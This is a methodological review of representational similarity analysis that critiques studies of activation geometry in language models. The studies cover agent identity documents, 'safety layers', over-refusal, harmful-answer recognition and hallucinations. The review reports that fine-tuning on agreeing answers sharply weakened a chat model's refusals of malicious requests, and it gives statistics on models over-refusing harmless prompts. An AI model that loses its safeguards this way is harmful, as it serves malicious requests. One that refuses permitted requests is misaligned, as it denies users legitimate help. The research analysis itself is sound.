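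Pinier and colleagues then compared the best layers with brain recordings from 25 people who solved the same puzzles with pictures. They averaged the activations for each pattern, which left 28 distances per matrix. For recordings aligned to eye movements, the correlations with the eight models ranged from 0.17 to 0.25, and the permutation tests gave *p*-values between 0.12 and 0.20. Pinier and colleagues suggest that these tests were too strict, and note that the correlations were significantly higher than those for two other kinds of recording. But that comparison treats the eight models as separate observations, though all were correlated with the same averaged human data, so it gives little evidence about whether the result would recur in other people.

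### Two references for meaning and output label

Comparing a network's class structure with competing references is more informative than using only one. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) used two references to tell whether a network groups inputs by meaning or by the output it has to produce. They trained small transformers on 800 artificial inputs. Each input consisted of an identifying number, a shade of red or blue, and a variety of one of four shapes. The correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Training treated the labels as unrelated, so they did not indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

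Their meaning reference set the similarity of each pair of inputs to the number of attributes they shared (0, 1 or 2). Their label reference gave 1 to pairs with the same label and 0 to all others. Throughout training, they correlated both references with the similarities between activation vectors in the last layer. The correlation with the meaning reference rose early, almost to 1 in some models, and then declined. The correlation with the label reference kept rising, especially in larger models. By the end of training, the largest model had mostly lost the graded similarities between labels.

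The two references overlap because inputs with the same label also share both attributes. With 100 inputs per label, the references correlate at 0.71, so a network that represented only the labels would score 0.71 for meaning. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without same-label pairs and found the same rise and fall.

Two more complicated artificial languages gave similar results, although in one of them the narrower models kept more of the meaning structure. All these networks saw the same data thousands of times, whereas language models see most of their training text only once, so the timing may differ for them. But the result shows that a comparison made at one point in training may not hold later.

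### The mimic effect

A reference RDM corresponds to a stated hypothesis, so a high correlation with it is easier to interpret than one between RDMs from two complex systems. Two systems that respond to different features can have similar RDMs because those features vary together in the test items, which *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls a mimic effect.

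One experiment used image networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. One network learned from ordinary photographs, and another from photographs with a single added pixel whose position identified the class. The second network classified the altered photographs perfectly but did no better than chance, 10%, without the pixel. The first network performed equally well with and without it.

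They had chosen the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between classes in the ordinary network. On photographs with the pixel, the correlation between the two networks' RDMs was almost as high as between two ordinary networks. When the positions were unrelated to the class distances, the correlation was much lower, even though that network also relied on a single pixel.

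The match was deliberate, so this experiment shows only that a high score is possible. To test a more plausible case, Dujmović and colleagues placed pixels according to a hierarchy of categories, with animate categories near each other and far from inanimate ones. A network that relied on these pixels matched human brain responses as well as an ordinary network did. Colour, texture and shape may all follow such a hierarchy in real photographs, but the study does not identify which of them, if any, produced earlier results.

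### The modulation effect

The score can also change when only the test items change, not the networks. Dujmović and colleagues call this a modulation effect and demonstrate it with two systems that transform the same two-dimensional inputs. Similarity depends on the straight-line distance between inputs in one system and on the angle between them in the other.

An invented example reproduces the effect. If one class has the inputs (4, 1) and (4, 2) and the other has (1, 4) and (2, 4), the straight-line distances and the angles between the six pairs of inputs correlate at 0.997. If one class instead has the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) and the other has (8, 9) and (9, 8), the correlation is −0.17. These two classes lie in nearly the same direction from the origin but at different distances from it, so only the straight-line distance separates them.

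If a representation consists of the relations between items, two systems with matching RDMs represent those items alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues respond that the match may still disappear with other items, and that it doesn't show which features each system uses. Researchers who want to know how a network works usually care about both.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Untrained networks tend to give similar activations for similar inputs, which can also make their RDMs match. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the first layers of image networks on 20 photographs. Two networks with randomly disturbed weights scored 0.99, while a trained network and a version fine-tuned for a related task scored 0.95.

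Their correction first measures the distances between the raw inputs. It then finds the multiple of these distances that best fits the layer's distances, and subtracts it:

α = Σ(input distance × layer distance) / Σ(input distance)²

For three pairs with input distances of 1, 2 and 3 and layer distances of 2, 3 and 7, α is 29/14, or 2.07. The remainders are −0.07, −1.14 and 0.79. The researcher computes the remainders for both networks and then correlates them. A similar correction for CKA lowered the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, which reversed their order.

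Cui and colleagues also tested whether each measure could distinguish related trained networks from random ones. For each of 50 pairs, they checked whether the similarity exceeded the upper limit of the 95% interval for random pairs. Averaged over all blocks of layers, the share of pairs that passed rose from 2% to 25% for RSA and from 24% to 50% for CKA. No pair passed in the deeper half of the network with any measure.

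The correction removes only what the chosen input distance captures. A single pixel hardly changes the distance between two photographs, so the correction would barely reduce the mimic effect. The correction can also remove too much, since a network may represent a class partly through properties already visible in the inputs.

### One feature behind an alignment

When researchers suspect that a particular feature contributes to a correlation, they can remove it and measure the correlation again. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) did this with concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive. Forty people chose the odd one out in triplets of German nouns. Their choices for all 9,880 triplets of 40 nouns gave a human RDM. Its correlations with the RDMs of five language models ranged from 0.14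 to 0.53.

Iaia and colleagues then used regression to predict each word's vector from its concreteness, subtracted the prediction and recomputed the distances. The correlation with the human RDM dropped by 20.6% on average, and by 26% for the model word2vec. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity in spelling changed the correlation by less than 7.6%.

Most of the alignment therefore remained, at least after removing what concreteness predicted linearly. The size of the drop also depends on the choice of nouns. Iaia and colleagues deliberately included very concrete and very abstract nouns but kept word length within a narrow range. A feature that hardly varies among the items can't contribute much to an RDM, so length might have contributed more if the nouns had differed more in length.

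### The same function with different matrices

A low correlation can also be misleading. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with very different RDMs. Changing the weights into the hidden layer alters its activations, and a compensating change to the weights out of it keeps the output the same. They used this freedom to arrange a linear network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They also altered a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants, while its class predictions for the whole training set stayed the same.

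Braun and colleagues show that a linear network's RDM is unique if the network solves its task with the smallest possible weights, or with the smallest possible combination of hidden activations and outgoing weights. Robustness to small random changes in the weights favours the second solution, but robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data do not. Networks trained under conditions that favour small weights may therefore be safer to compare, but their RDMs could still differ if the networks minimise different quantities.

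Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found that a much more limited change is enough. In their simplest example, the inputs are directions on a circle and a layer has four units, whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction. If four test inputs match these directions, each input activates a single unit, and the activations for any two different inputs have a dot product of 0. If all the preferred directions turn by 45 degrees, each input activates two units, and the activations for neighbouring inputs have a dot product of 0.5. A linear readout can recover the input direction perfectly in both cases.

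They found that the RDM stays the same for every set of inputs only if the change rotates or reflects the activation vectors. They also found that training can make such arrangements drift, so the RDM may change even when performance does not.

### Controlled items and explicit hypotheses

Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing RDMs with references that express clear hypotheses, such as one based on image brightness, rather than abandoning the method. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* recommends manipulating images so that competing features are no longer correlated. Putting both forms in both classes does much the same for prompts. This works only for features the researcher has thought of.

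Wu and Khosla compare 16 language models using a method they call counterfactual RSA. They correlate one model's distances between ordinary sentences with another model's distances between ordinary and altered sentences. If an alteration lowers the correlation, the agreement between the models depended partly on what the alteration changed. Changes to logical scope (which part of a sentence a word such as "not" or "every" applies to) lowered the correlation more than changes to syntax, to who did what to whom, or to the order of a discourse.

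They also address a problem that arises when the items belong to classes. Two RDMs that each correlate with the 0/1 reference at 0.87 will correlate with each other at about 0.76 even if they have nothing else in common. In a simulation by Wu and Khosla with 20 items in five classes, the RDMs of two representations with the same class centres but differently arranged members correlated at 0.93. When the arrangements within classes were identical but the centres were rearranged, the correlation was only 0.14.

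The proposed remedy is to give more weight to pairs of items that lie close together. For ordinary web text, the correlation between language models was about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. When the classes are known in advance, a simpler check is to correlate the two models' distances separately within each class.

### Which problems also affect a class gap

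A class gap can be measured in a single network without a second system for comparison, but it is even more exposed to confounds than a match between two RDMs. A confounding feature can make two RDMs match only if its distances follow the same order as the distances between the classes, whereas it can produce a class gap just by differing between the classes. With only two classes, there is just one between-class mean, so the confound has no finer structure to reproduce.

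The class gap also depends on the test items and on similarities in the inputs. The correction of Cui and colleagues can be applied directly to the gap by subtracting α times the input gap. If a layer has a gap of 0.20, the inputs have a gap of 0.10 and α is 1.5, the correction subtracts 0.15 and leaves a gap of 0.05. The corrected gap is only as trustworthy as the distance used to compare the inputs, and an untrained network remains a useful second check.

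Colour and label can overlap much as meaning and label do. Suppose a network trained on the coloured shapes has collapsed completely, with distances of 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others. Red and blue inputs would still have a class gap of about 0.25, because a quarter of same-colour pairs also share a label. Excluding those pairs would reduce the gap to zero.

Changing a network's weights can also alter the gap without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a researcher adds a hidden unit that is 10 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one, but has no outgoing connections. The output stays the same, while the squared Euclidean class gap grows by 100. Comparing the gaps of two networks therefore can't establish that one uses the distinction more than the other. The bias towards easily learned properties already made that inference doubtful.

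The circular example depends more on sampling. If two neighbouring inputs form one class and the other two form another, turning the preferred directions by 45 degrees raises the squared Euclidean class gap from 0 to 0.5. But if each class covers its entire half of the circle, the gap is 0.81 for any preferred directions. Individual distances still change, but with enough evenly spread items the changes cancel out in the class gap.

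## Reading published class distances in language models

Few papers report everything in the model results line, but readers can often use the means, spreads and group sizes to work out what is missing. Five studies of language models show how much such checks can reveal. The first reports enough numbers for a reader to redo much of the analysis.

### One agent description in eight wordings

A persistent agent is a language model set up to keep the same memory and character across conversations, usually with the help of a document that describes who it is. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) asked whether such a document puts the model into a characteristic region of activation space. The document describes an agent called YAR and is 609 words (1,631 tokens) long, mostly in Russian. Vasilenko compared the original and seven paraphrases with seven similarly structured documents about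 other agents, such as a financial analyst, a legal advisor and a fitness coach. For each document, Vasilenko averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over all tokens, then computed cosine distances.

| Layer | Within the YAR group (28 pairs) | Between YAR and the controls (56 pairs) | Difference (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0106 ± 0.0032 | 0.0260 ± 0.0036 | 0.0154 |
| 16 | 0.0121 ± 0.0034 | 0.0329 ± 0.0057 | 0.0208 |
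| 24 | 0.0070 ± 0.0022 | 0.0221 ± 0.0039 | 0.0151 |

The ± is the standard deviation over pairs. The last column and the other figures marked as calculated are not in the paper but were computed from its printed values. The two sets of distances hardly overlap. Of the 1,568 possible comparisons between a within distance and a between distance, the within distance is larger in only two at layer 16 and in none at the other layers. Vasilenko chose the three layers before collecting data, so the result does not come from searching for the best layer.

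Vasilenko concludes that the document produces "attractor-like geometry". An attractor is a state that a system approaches from many starting points, but Vasilenko claims only that versions of the document cluster together. The eight versions are paraphrases of one text, so the within-class distance measures how far apart paraphrases lie, and paraphrases of almost any text would probably lie close together.

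Vasilenko tested this objection by paraphrasing one of the controls, the financial analyst "Sigma", seven times. At layer 16, the Sigma versions were 0.0144 apart on average, while the distance between agents was 0.0392. Vasilenko accepts that clustering of paraphrases is a general property of language models, which leaves the weaker claim that YAR's versions cluster more tightly than Sigma's. In Llama, the *p*-values for that comparison are 0.091, 0.053 and 0.044, all above the threshold of 0.0167 that Vasilenko set for three layers. In a second model, Gemma 2 9B, two of the three layers meet the threshold, but only in a test that treats pairs as independent.

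The paper's document lengths also seem inconsistent. Vasilenko attributes YAR's tighter cluster partly to its length, 609 words against Sigma's 146, but reports elsewhere that every control is within 15% of YAR's length in tokens. If Sigma is that short, its versions could lie farther apart just because each average includes fewer tokens.

### The distances among the controls

Calculating a class gap requires the mean within-class distance of both classes, but the main comparison uses only the YAR mean. Subtracting one class's mean instead of the average of the two changes the result by half the difference between the two class means. If the controls are more spread out than the YAR versions, the published difference is larger than the class gap.

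The tables give no mean for the 21 distances among the controls, but a reader can estimate it at layer 24. There the appendix gives the cosine distance between the two centroids as 0.0105. For vectors of similar length and distances this small, the centroid distance is approximately the between-class mean minus half of each within-class mean, with self-distances included. If *W* is the mean distance among the controls, then

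0.0105 ≈ 0.0221 − ½ × (7/8 × 0.0070) − ½ × (6/7 × *W*)

which gives *W* ≈ 0.020. The controls are therefore nearly as far from each other as they are from the YAR documents, at 0.022. The calculated class gap is about 0.009, compared with the difference of 0.015 in the table. Much of the published contrast comes from comparing one tight group of paraphrases with seven unrelated descriptions.

The same calculation gives a different result for Gemma, whose controls are about 0.0045 apart and 0.0075 from the YAR documents. The YAR documents therefore differ from all seven controls in some way, which could be the agent's identity, the topic, or the style of the original document.

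### Significance and effect size

At layer 16, Welch's *t*-test gives *p* = 1.4 × 10<sup>−33</sup>. The test treats the 84 distances as independent, although they come from only 15 documents. There are 6,435 ways to choose eight documents out of 15, so a test that relabels documents can't give an exact *p*-value below 1/6,435, or 0.00016 (calculated). The paper still reports a permutation *p*-value below 0.0001, because none of 10,000 permutations exceeded the observed difference.

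The problem is clearer in a later test, which compares eight YAR documents with only three controls. There are 165 ways to split the documents into groups of these sizes, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.006, but the reported value is again below 0.0001. About 60 of 10,000 random relabellings would match the true labelling. The reported value is therefore possible only if the test shuffled distances instead of documents, or didn't count relabellings that tie with the true one.

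Both limits are below 0.0167, so the differences could still be significant after the *p*-values are corrected. But relabelling single documents also treats the eight wordings as if they were eight agents. For a claim about agents, all wordings of one agent must keep the same label, so there are only eight ways to choose the agent that stands out, and the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/8, or 0.125. Lowering that minimum would require more agents rather than more paraphrases of YAR.

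Cohen's *d* is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, usually the pooled standard deviation within the groups. For layer 16, the paper prints a *d* of 1.886, which results from dividing the difference of 0.0208 by 0.0110, the standard deviation of all 84 distances together. The difference between the groups inflates that standard deviation, which lowers *d*. Using the pooled standard deviation of 0.0051 gives a *d* of about 4.1 (calculated). With 28 and 56 pairs, the formula behind the printed value can't give a value above about 2.1, however far apart the groups are.

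This matters for a conclusion that Vasilenko draws from shortened documents. The table gives the results for layer 8.

| Text averaged | Within | Between | Difference (calculated) | Printed *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 0.0154 | 1.91 |
| First 512 tokens | 0.0141 | 0.0248 | 0.0107 | 3.09 |
| First 256 tokens | 0.0106 | 0.0153 | 0.0047 | 2.37 |

The *d* values of 3.09 and 2.37 for the shortened documents are above the limit of 2.1, so they must come from a different formula. Vasilenko reads these larger values as evidence that shortening amplifies the effect, and infers that the first sections carry most of the identity signal. But with the pooled standard deviation, the full documents have a *d* of about 4.4 (calculated). If the other two values use that formula, shortening weakens the effect.

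### Layout, pooling and length

The controls for layout are better than in most studies of this kind. Vasilenko first replaced only the blocks of machine-readable commands in the controls with YAR's, which changed the mean distance in Llama by 0.0009. Three further documents had the same eleven section headings, the same commands and nearly the same length as YAR's, but described an accountant, a teacher and a fitness coach. At layer 16, they were 0.0258 from the YAR group. This is less than the 0.0329 of the original controls but more than twice the distance between paraphrases, so layout alone can't explain the result.

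Vasilenko estimates that structure contributes about 15% of the effect in Llama, but the share calculated from the printed means is larger. The drop in distance from 0.0329 to 0.0258 is 34% of the original difference of 0.0208, and the corresponding share at layer 24 is 26%. In Gemma, matching the layout reduced the distance at layer 24 only from 0.0075 to 0.0074.

The main result also held in Gemma at all three layers. At layer 16, for example, the mean distance was 0.0032 within classes and 0.0082 between them. The contrast is therefore unlikely to be specific to Llama, but it could still depend on the documents, which were the same for both models.

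Vasilenko also repeated the analysis with the last token's vector instead of the average. The effect disappeared, with mean distances of 0.234 within the YAR group and 0.238 between it and the controls. Cutting the documents to 512 or 256 tokens did not restore it. Vasilenko infers that the information is spread over the whole sequence and that the last token mainly reflects what comes next.

A last-token vector reflects the document's final token as well as its content, and cutting a document after 512 tokens makes it end on an arbitrary word. The within-class distance rose to 0.761 for the shortened documents, as one would expect if their final words differed. Adding the same closing sentence to every document would show whether the content or the final word caused the increase.

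Averages over tokens are less reliable when the documents differ in length. In another experiment, Vasilenko measured how far other texts were from the YAR centroid. At layer 8 of Llama, 30 random excerpts from the YAR document, each about 88 words long, had a mean distance of 0.583. An unrelated paper about protein folding, cut to 4,096 tokens, had a distance of 0.366. In Gemma, the protein paper was also closer than the average excerpt, at 0.172 compared with 0.365.

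A measure of agent identity should not place a paper about proteins closer to YAR than excerpts from YAR's own description. Length is a likely reason, since very large activations at the first token would affect the average of a short text more than that of a long one. The effect of length also weakens another result, in which Vasilenko's own preprint was closer to the centroid than the protein paper was, because the preprint, at 1,361 tokens, was much closer in length to the YAR documents. Vasilenko treats the protein paper's greater length as a disadvantage, but the excerpts suggest that being short is a greater disadvantage.

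A five-sentence summary of YAR did better than the excerpts, with a distance of 0.248. It was also 88 words long, so length does not explain its advantage. But the summary consisted of complete sentences, while a random excerpt may contain fragments or commands, so the advantage could come from form, meaning or both.

Vasilenko also ran a small intervention, adding a vector pointing from the control centroid to the YAR centroid to Llama's activations at layer 24 and scoring the answers to five prompts on five yes-or-no criteria. The mean score rose from 1.40 to 1.80 at the weakest setting but fell to 0.40 at the strongest. The rise amounts to two of the 25 judgements, and the experiment had no random vector of the same length for comparison, so this is too little to show that the distances matter for behaviour. Vasilenko calls the experiment exploratory.

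### Normal and malicious prompts, layer by layer

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, come closer to comparing two real classes. They wanted to find where chat models begin to treat malicious prompts differently from normal ones. They took 100 prompts of each kind and drew 500 random pairs of each of three types: two normal prompts, two malicious prompts, and one of each. For every pair, they computed the cosine similarity between the two prompts' last-token activations in each layer of four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

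All the prompts used the same template, so they ended in the same token. This avoids the problem with Vasilenko's last-token test. In the early layers, normal-malicious pairs were about as similar as normal-normal pairs. The two similarity curves separated from some middle layer onwards, and the gap widened before levelling off. Pairs of malicious prompts remained similar in all layers.

Li and colleagues measured the separation by subtracting the angle between two normal prompts from the angle between a normal and a malicious one. Like Vasilenko's study, this uses the within-class value for only one class, but here the omission probably biases the result in the opposite direction. Suppose that normal prompts are 0.4 apart, malicious prompts 0.1 apart, and prompts of different kinds 0.5 apart. Subtracting only the normal value gives 0.10, while the class gap is 0.25. Because malicious prompts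 form the tighter class, the published curves probably understate the separation.

The most informative comparison is with the same models before safety training. Li and colleagues saw no noticeable gap in any layer of the three available base models. If differences in topic or wording were enough to separate the prompts at the last token, the base models would probably have shown a gap too. This supports their view that safety training created the gap.

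It does not support their further statement that base models can't tell normal and malicious queries apart. Classes can be separable even when their average similarities barely differ, so testing that statement would require a linear probe. It is also unclear which distinction the chat models' activations reflect. At the end of the template, activations tend to group by refusal rather than harmfulness, and Li and colleagues link the similarity of malicious prompts to the uniform way the models begin their refusals.

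The paper shows the variation across pairs as a shaded band but does not test the difference. Li and colleagues argue that 500 pairs are enough for the mean curves to represent the model's behaviour. But the uncertainty depends mainly on the 100 prompts in each class, so readers would need a bootstrap over prompts to estimate it.

Li and colleagues decided which layers matter by changing the model's weights rather than relying on the distances. They multiplied the weights in different ranges of layers by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless but alarming prompts the model refused. Llama-2-7b-chat normally refused 169. Increasing the weights in layers 6 to 14 by 15% raised this to 297, while including layer 5 as well gave only 189. They called the layers in the range with the greatest effect the safety layers.

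They then froze these layers while fine-tuning the models on new data. In one test, the training examples contained no malicious content, but every answer began by agreeing to the request. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of malicious requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not refuse from 5.8% to 42.7%, compared with 6.2% when the safety layers were frozen. Freezing other ranges of layers did not preserve safety. This is good evidence that the chosen layers matter for refusal, but it does not show that the model uses the measured distance, because freezing the layers affected everything they do.

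### The same comparison in a study of over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, repeated the layer comparison with Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They sampled 500 pairs of each type, as before, and the curves again separated in the middle layers. They describe this separation as direct evidence that safety layers exist.

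The repetition extends the pattern to two new model families, but it is weaker evidence about safety than the original. The normal prompts came from Alpaca and the malicious ones from jailbreak attacks, so the classes could differ in length, format and vocabulary as well as intent. Zhang and colleagues did not include base models in this comparison, so they had no comparable check on these differences.

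In a second analysis, malicious prompts were more similar to over-refused prompts than to normal ones. Zhang and colleagues had also trained probes on 70% of a set of 100 malicious and 100 normal prompts and tested them on the rest. The probes distinguished these two classes well but classified most over-refused prompts as malicious. Repeating the experiment with 1,000 prompts per class gave the same result.

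From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can't effectively distinguish over-refused prompts from malicious ones. But the probes weren't trained to make that distinction. A probe that separates Alpaca instructions from attacks may rely on alarming words or on the model's upcoming refusal, and over-refused prompts share both with malicious ones. Training a new probe on over-refused and malicious prompts would test the claim directly. The two-dimensional plots in which the classes overlap can't replace this test because, for Llama's last layer, they show only 47% of the variance.

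Zhang and colleagues also used the similarities in safety training, giving less weight to malicious examples that lay close to the centroid of over-refused prompts. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, this reduced the refusal rate on a set of difficult harmless prompts from 74.7% to 54.6%. The attack success rate fell from 11.7% to 9.6% on one safety test but rose from 6.4% to 12.9% on another. The similarities are therefore useful for selecting training examples, even though they don't establish why the model refuses.

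### Distances to class centres

A published "intra-class distance" may be the average distance from each item to the centre of its class, rather than between pairs of items. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) used this definition in *SG-Bench*, and measured inter-class distance between the two class centres. They wanted to explain why language models that refuse malicious requests often fail to recognise harmful answers written by others.

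The items were harmful and harmless answers to 1,442 malicious requests. The failure rate in the table is the average for two tasks, choosing the better of two answers and judging whether a single answer is safe.

| Model | Failure rate | Distance between centres | Mean distance to own centre | Ratio (own centre to between centres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-chat | 41.7% | 117.5 | 196.5 | 1.67 |
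| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 41.5% | 44.8 | 73.2 | 1.63 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 27.9% | 165.8 | 240.5 | 1.45 |
| InternLM2-7B-chat | 15.5% | 97.1 | 125.9 | 1.29 |

Even when the ratio is above 1, answers can lie closer on average to answers in their own class than to those in the other. If all items are about equally far from their centres, the mean squared distance between two items of the same class is twice the square of their mean distance to the centre, or about 31,700 for InternLM2. Pairs from different classes have the same value plus the squared distance between the centres, or about 41,100 (both calculated).

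The ratio is also a poor measure of separability. In the example of the round classes, points were about 64 from their class centre and the centres were 6 apart, so the ratio was more than 10. The best boundary still made almost no errors.

Mou and colleagues conclude that models whose representations separate the classes better are also safer on the two tasks. The four models have the same order by ratio and by failure rate, but this would happen by chance one time in 24. The paper evaluates ten open models and gives distances for only these four. The agreement also depends on averaging the failure rates over the two tasks. The activations come from the answers in the judgement task, where the failure rates in the table's order are 36.9%, 26.7%, 40.4% and 15.2%. The rank correlation between these rates and the ratio is only 0.4 (calculated).

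The harmless and harmful answers also differ in source model, opening words and compliance, because they were not matched on these. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the harmless answers, which refuse the request. An older model, text-davinci-003, wrote the harmful ones by continuing a first sentence such as "Sure, here is". The paper reports no spread for the distances and no significance test, so the result is best read as a hypothesis about four models.

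### Whole distributions of distances

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, compared complete distributions instead of averages. They asked ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters 200 questions about recurring events in 2020 and 2022, and each model answered every question 150 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers as genuine or hallucinated, meaning fluent but factually wrong, and agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of 1,000 sampled answers.

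Ricco and colleagues passed the ten models' finished answers through a separate sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector, here of 384 numbers. The distances therefore compare texts rather than the models' activations, although the study's statistical methods would work equally well for activations.

For each question and model, they collected the distances between pairs of genuine answers and between pairs of hallucinated answers. They compared the two sets of distances using the Wasserstein distance. For sets of equal size, this is the average absolute difference between values when both sets are sorted and paired in order. If the genuine distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the hallucinated distances are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which average to a Wasserstein distance of 0.3.

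Ricco and colleagues then reassigned the labels 100 times and recomputed the value each time. Relabelling answers is right because the model generated each one independently. For Qwen2.5-32B, the true labels gave a larger value than expected by chance for nearly all questions. This supports their claim that genuine and hallucinated answers differ in how tightly they cluster. The comparison leaves out the distances between the two groups, so it cannot show whether they lie in different places.

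The difference in spread is also to be expected with factual questions, because correct answers must contain the same fact while wrong answers can vary widely. Ricco and colleagues give a similar reason for their hypothesis. The distances don't show their further claim, that hallucinations are failures to retrieve knowledge the model has. That claim rests on their decision to study only questions that a model sometimes answered correctly.

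In the original space, the ratio of between-class to within-class distance averaged 1.13. Ricco and colleagues then used Fisher discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled classes relative to the variation within them. Along this direction, the ratio rose to 7.26, with a standard deviation of 5.60.

The increase is less impressive than it looks because the method chooses the direction to make the ratio large. With at most 150 answers and 384 dimensions, an unrestricted version could usually place each class at a single point however the answers were labeled, which would make the ratio infinite. Ricco and colleagues limited this with a penalty, but they don't report the ratio for shuffled labels or for answers not used to find the direction.

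Their classification test is more convincing because it uses held-out answers. They trained on two thirds of the answers to a question and classified the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. Average accuracy was 87.2%. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases detected with the share of detections that were correct, was 90.7%. Interpreting these scores also requires knowing how common each label was. If 83% of answers were hallucinated, labelling every answer as hallucinated would give the same F1 score.

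The result applies to new answers to the same question. A model that answers a question 150 times may repeat itself, so the test answers can closely resemble the training answers. This is acceptable for Ricco and colleagues' purpose of extending a few dozen labels to many answers. The result doesn't show that one direction identifies hallucinations across questions, which they leave for future work.

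### The studies compared

| Check | Vasilenko | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Mou and colleagues | Ricco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several distinct items in each class | No, one class is a single text reworded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each question |
| Control for differences in form or source | Yes, for layout | Partly, same template and base models | No | No | Yes, same question and model |
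| Separate within-class distances for both classes | No | Yes | Partly, in separate analyses | No | Yes |
| Spread of the distances | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Valid test that relabels items | No | No | No | No | Yes, for a difference in spread |
| Classification of held-out items | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, within a question |
| More than one model | Yes, 2 | Yes, 4 | Yes, 3 | Yes, 4 | Yes, 10 |
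| Intervention on the network | Five prompts, no random control | Yes, on whole layers | Yes, through retraining | No | No |
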